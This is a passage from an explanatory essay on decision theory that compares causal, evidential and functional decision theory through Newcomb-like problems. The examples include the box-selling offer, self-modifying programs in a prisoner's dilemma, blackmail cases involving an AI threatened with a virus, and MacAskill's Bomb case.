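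Schwarz objects that "depends" is ambiguous in a way that hides the disagreement. If evidential dependence counts, EDT will often do better than FDT, but if only causal dependence counts, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a similar complaint and argues that evidential agents do best in the smoking lesion case, because people who don't smoke are healthier on average. That example is doubtful, since people who give up smoking because of a decision theory may be as likely to have the lesion as anyone else.

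Demski proposes a more exact measure, the average payoff before the agent has observed anything, calculated from the probabilities in the problem description. MacAskill objects with the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since tried both and found that she prefers hummus. She should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that the best plan by her original probabilities was to eat whichever she turned out to like, so the measure gives the right answer. The measure is well defined, at least for a single agent with no uncertainty about logic. But it assumes that an agent should care about payoffs in situations she knows she isn't in, and causal and evidential theorists deny this when the boxes are transparent.

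### Paying for a box that is probably empty

In Newcomb's problem, the causal agent misses a prize but doesn't lose any of his own money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) describe an offer that does make him lose money. A seller offers him two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he can't make his choice less predictable to her by randomizing.

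Whichever box he buys contains money only if she was wrong, so on average he loses 25 cents:

0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

A causal buyer calculates differently, using his probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₀ that she predicted he would buy box 1, box 2 or neither. These add up to 1.

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The expected gain from buying that box seems to be at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying it. Both calculations are correct for the probabilities they use. The buyer makes his 50% estimate before treating his own choice as evidence. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty.

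Lewis's reply is less convincing here. The seller isn't offering a prize to irrational people, and the buyer accepts that he would lose nothing by declining to buy, whatever she predicted. When he finds his box empty, he can only say that he should have bought the other one.

A causal theorist might object that the buyer "loses" only on an evidential average, so Oesterheld and Conitzer add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

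One reply Oesterheld and Conitzer consider is that the buyer could be unpredictable, but he would have to be completely so. If the seller were right only 51% of the time, she could still profit by putting $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would expect to gain at least 1 cent but would lose about 1 cent on average. People are often more predictable than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

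The buyer would make money by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict to choose a box. But CDT never gives him a positive reason to toss it, because he would do so only if the boxes already seemed equally good. And if the seller could see him toss the coin, she could empty both boxes.

Some causal theorists add a requirement that a choice be "ratifiable", meaning that it still looks best to someone who knows she will make it. This doesn't help if the buyer can't toss a coin to decide. If he knows he will take box 1, box 2 looks better, and if he knows he will take neither, both look worth buying.

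He could also follow the plan he would have made on Monday. That saves the 20 cents, but it doesn't help with the original offer, because the seller has already made her prediction by the time he starts planning. To decline that offer as well, he would have to set something that influenced her prediction, as in Spohn's and Barnett's theories.

Another repair is for him to consider several sets of probabilities instead of one, and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. Box 1 is probably empty on one set and box 2 is probably empty on another, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more on every set. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this repair as a substantial change to CDT, since the usual formula requires one probability for each outcome. They consider the original offer a devastating counterexample to the orthodox theory.

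### Agents that rewrite themselves

Like the buyer on Monday, a causal agent can see in advance that it will later make a choice it would now like to prevent. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that can change its own code. Events happen in this order:

1. The program may rewrite itself.
2. Somebody copies it.
3. Each of the two programs may rewrite itself.
4. They play the prisoner's dilemma against each other.

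At step 1, CDT recommends rewriting the code to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and each program will get 2 instead of 1. If the program doesn't do this, CDT recommends leaving the code alone at step 3, because a change to one program no longer affects the other. The program's goal and the physical graph stay the same throughout, but the program can set a node that influences both players at step 1 and not at step 3.

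A causal theorist can defend this change of advice on the grounds that copying ends the program's influence over the other player. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept a similar defence of CDT in Newcomb's problem, where the agent loses influence over the opaque box once the predictor has examined her. They point out that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday in their own example.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent that could rewrite itself would fix only some of the problems with its decision theory. It would adopt rules that do well against predictors who examine it after the rewrite, but not against those who examined it before.

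They show this with two versions of a case in which a researcher threatens an AI with a virus. The virus will cost the AI $150 million unless it pays her $100 million, and she will release it only if she is confident that the AI will pay. In the version called counterfactual blackmail, she has obtained the AI's current code. Once the virus is out, paying saves the AI $50 million, so CDT recommends paying. She foresees this and releases the virus. She would not have released it if the AI had rewritten itself to refuse before she obtained the code. CDT recommends making that change in time, and even paying for the opportunity to make it.

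In retro blackmail, the researcher already has the AI's original code when it gets the chance to rewrite itself, but she hasn't yet decided whether to attack. A causal AI reasons that nothing it does now can affect the copy she is studying. Let c be its probability that the copy would rewrite itself to refuse, in which case she won't attack. Its expected losses are:

Stay willing to pay: (1 − c) × $100 million

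Rewrite itself to refuse: (1 − c) × $150 million

It therefore doesn't rewrite itself. If it were certain that the copy wouldn't either, it would pay almost $50 million to stop anyone from making the change for it. The copy reasons the same way, so the researcher attacks. A functional AI treats its own decision and the copy's as one output, so it rewrites itself and loses nothing. Barnett's theory should protect the AI here too.

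Yudkowsky and Soares say that, as far as they know, a functional agent facing fair problems would never want to switch to another theory. In their version of the blackmail case, the agent can pay $1,000 to prevent $1 million of damage. Suppose the blackmailer has a probability e of threatening someone who will refuse. Refusing then costs e × $1,000,000 on average, and paying costs $1,000. The functional agent refuses, even with the threat in front of her, as long as e is below 0.1%. (They say that she would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but their formula implies that she would still refuse. They probably meant 0.11%.)

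Schwarz accepts that an engineer might want to build agents that resist blackmail and cooperate with their twins, but suggests doing so by changing what the agents want. If each twin cares as much about the other's payoff as its own, cooperating is worth 4 if the other cooperates and 3 if it defects, while defecting is worth 3 or 2, so CDT recommends cooperating. An agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that such situations practically never arise. A functional theorist can reply that changing what agents want doesn't tell a selfish agent how to get what it already wants.

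MacAskill would use CDT to evaluate characters as well as acts. The best character to have might be one that refuses to pay, even though refusing is the wrong act once the threat has been made. Demski finds this separation of character from act unsatisfying, because a causal agent would still often prefer its future self to use a different theory.

### The Bomb case

MacAskill argues that FDT fails a more basic test than any of these, which is that an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the one with the best result. In his example, Bomb, an agent must choose between two open boxes. Taking the left box means burning slowly to death, because it contains a live bomb. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation took the right one. She left a note explaining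 that she had predicted the agent would take the right box. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. Nobody else is alive, and no one will ever predict the agent's choices again.

CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left box, which contains the bomb. On the logical graph, the agent's procedure determines the simulation's choice, so if the procedure's output were "left", there would almost certainly be no bomb. Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left box carries a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, and a policy of taking the right box costs about $100. The first policy is better unless she values avoiding that death at more than $10²⁶.

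Demski defends taking the left box on these grounds. Demski also thinks that anyone who describes a decision problem should explain how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge a theory by how its followers do on average across that whole process. Demski compares an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and regrets it after losing. But the gambler placed her bet before she knew the result, while the agent can see the bomb and can still take the other box.

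A commenter on MacAskill's post noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty left box, its choice depends on what the agent's procedure does on seeing an empty box. Changing what she does on seeing a bomb wouldn't change the prediction, so FDT would also recommend paying the $100. If the simulation saw a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the simulation. This resembles Neal's argument for one-boxing, and it likewise requires her to care what happens to the real person if she is the simulation. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so she would know she isn't it.

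*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence of FDT, argues that one-boxing must be right if the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. Critics of FDT's verdict in Bomb can accept that dependence and still deny that it matters once the agent has seen the bomb.

In another example, from Bentham's Bulldog, everyone in the world is asleep, and a predictor wakes only those who, he predicts, will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no further benefit. He is right 99.9% of the time. FDT recommends that a person who woke up thirty years ago cut off her leg, although she is already awake. The case has the same structure as Parfit's case of the stranded driver, who many people think should pay after her rescue. But they may think so because she made a promise to somebody who helped her, and the sleeper made no promise.

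Schwarz describes a man who is certain that having children would make him miserable. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than never have existed. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he has a worse life than a causal agent in his position would. A commenter objected that the family could never have started if every generation's choice had to match the previous one's. Schwarz replied that he meant only that the choices probably match.

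*Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"* (2026) tries to explain why someone might take the bomb without claiming that this changes the past. The post proposes that a person commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. Loyalty to her past self then leads her to take the bomb, even though she can see that she will die. The post describes this as a rule for binding one's future self to choices that may be irrational when the time comes, and its author thinks it gives the same practical advice as FDT. But it gives someone who never made the commitment no reason to take the bomb, whereas FDT recommends taking it with or without the commitment.
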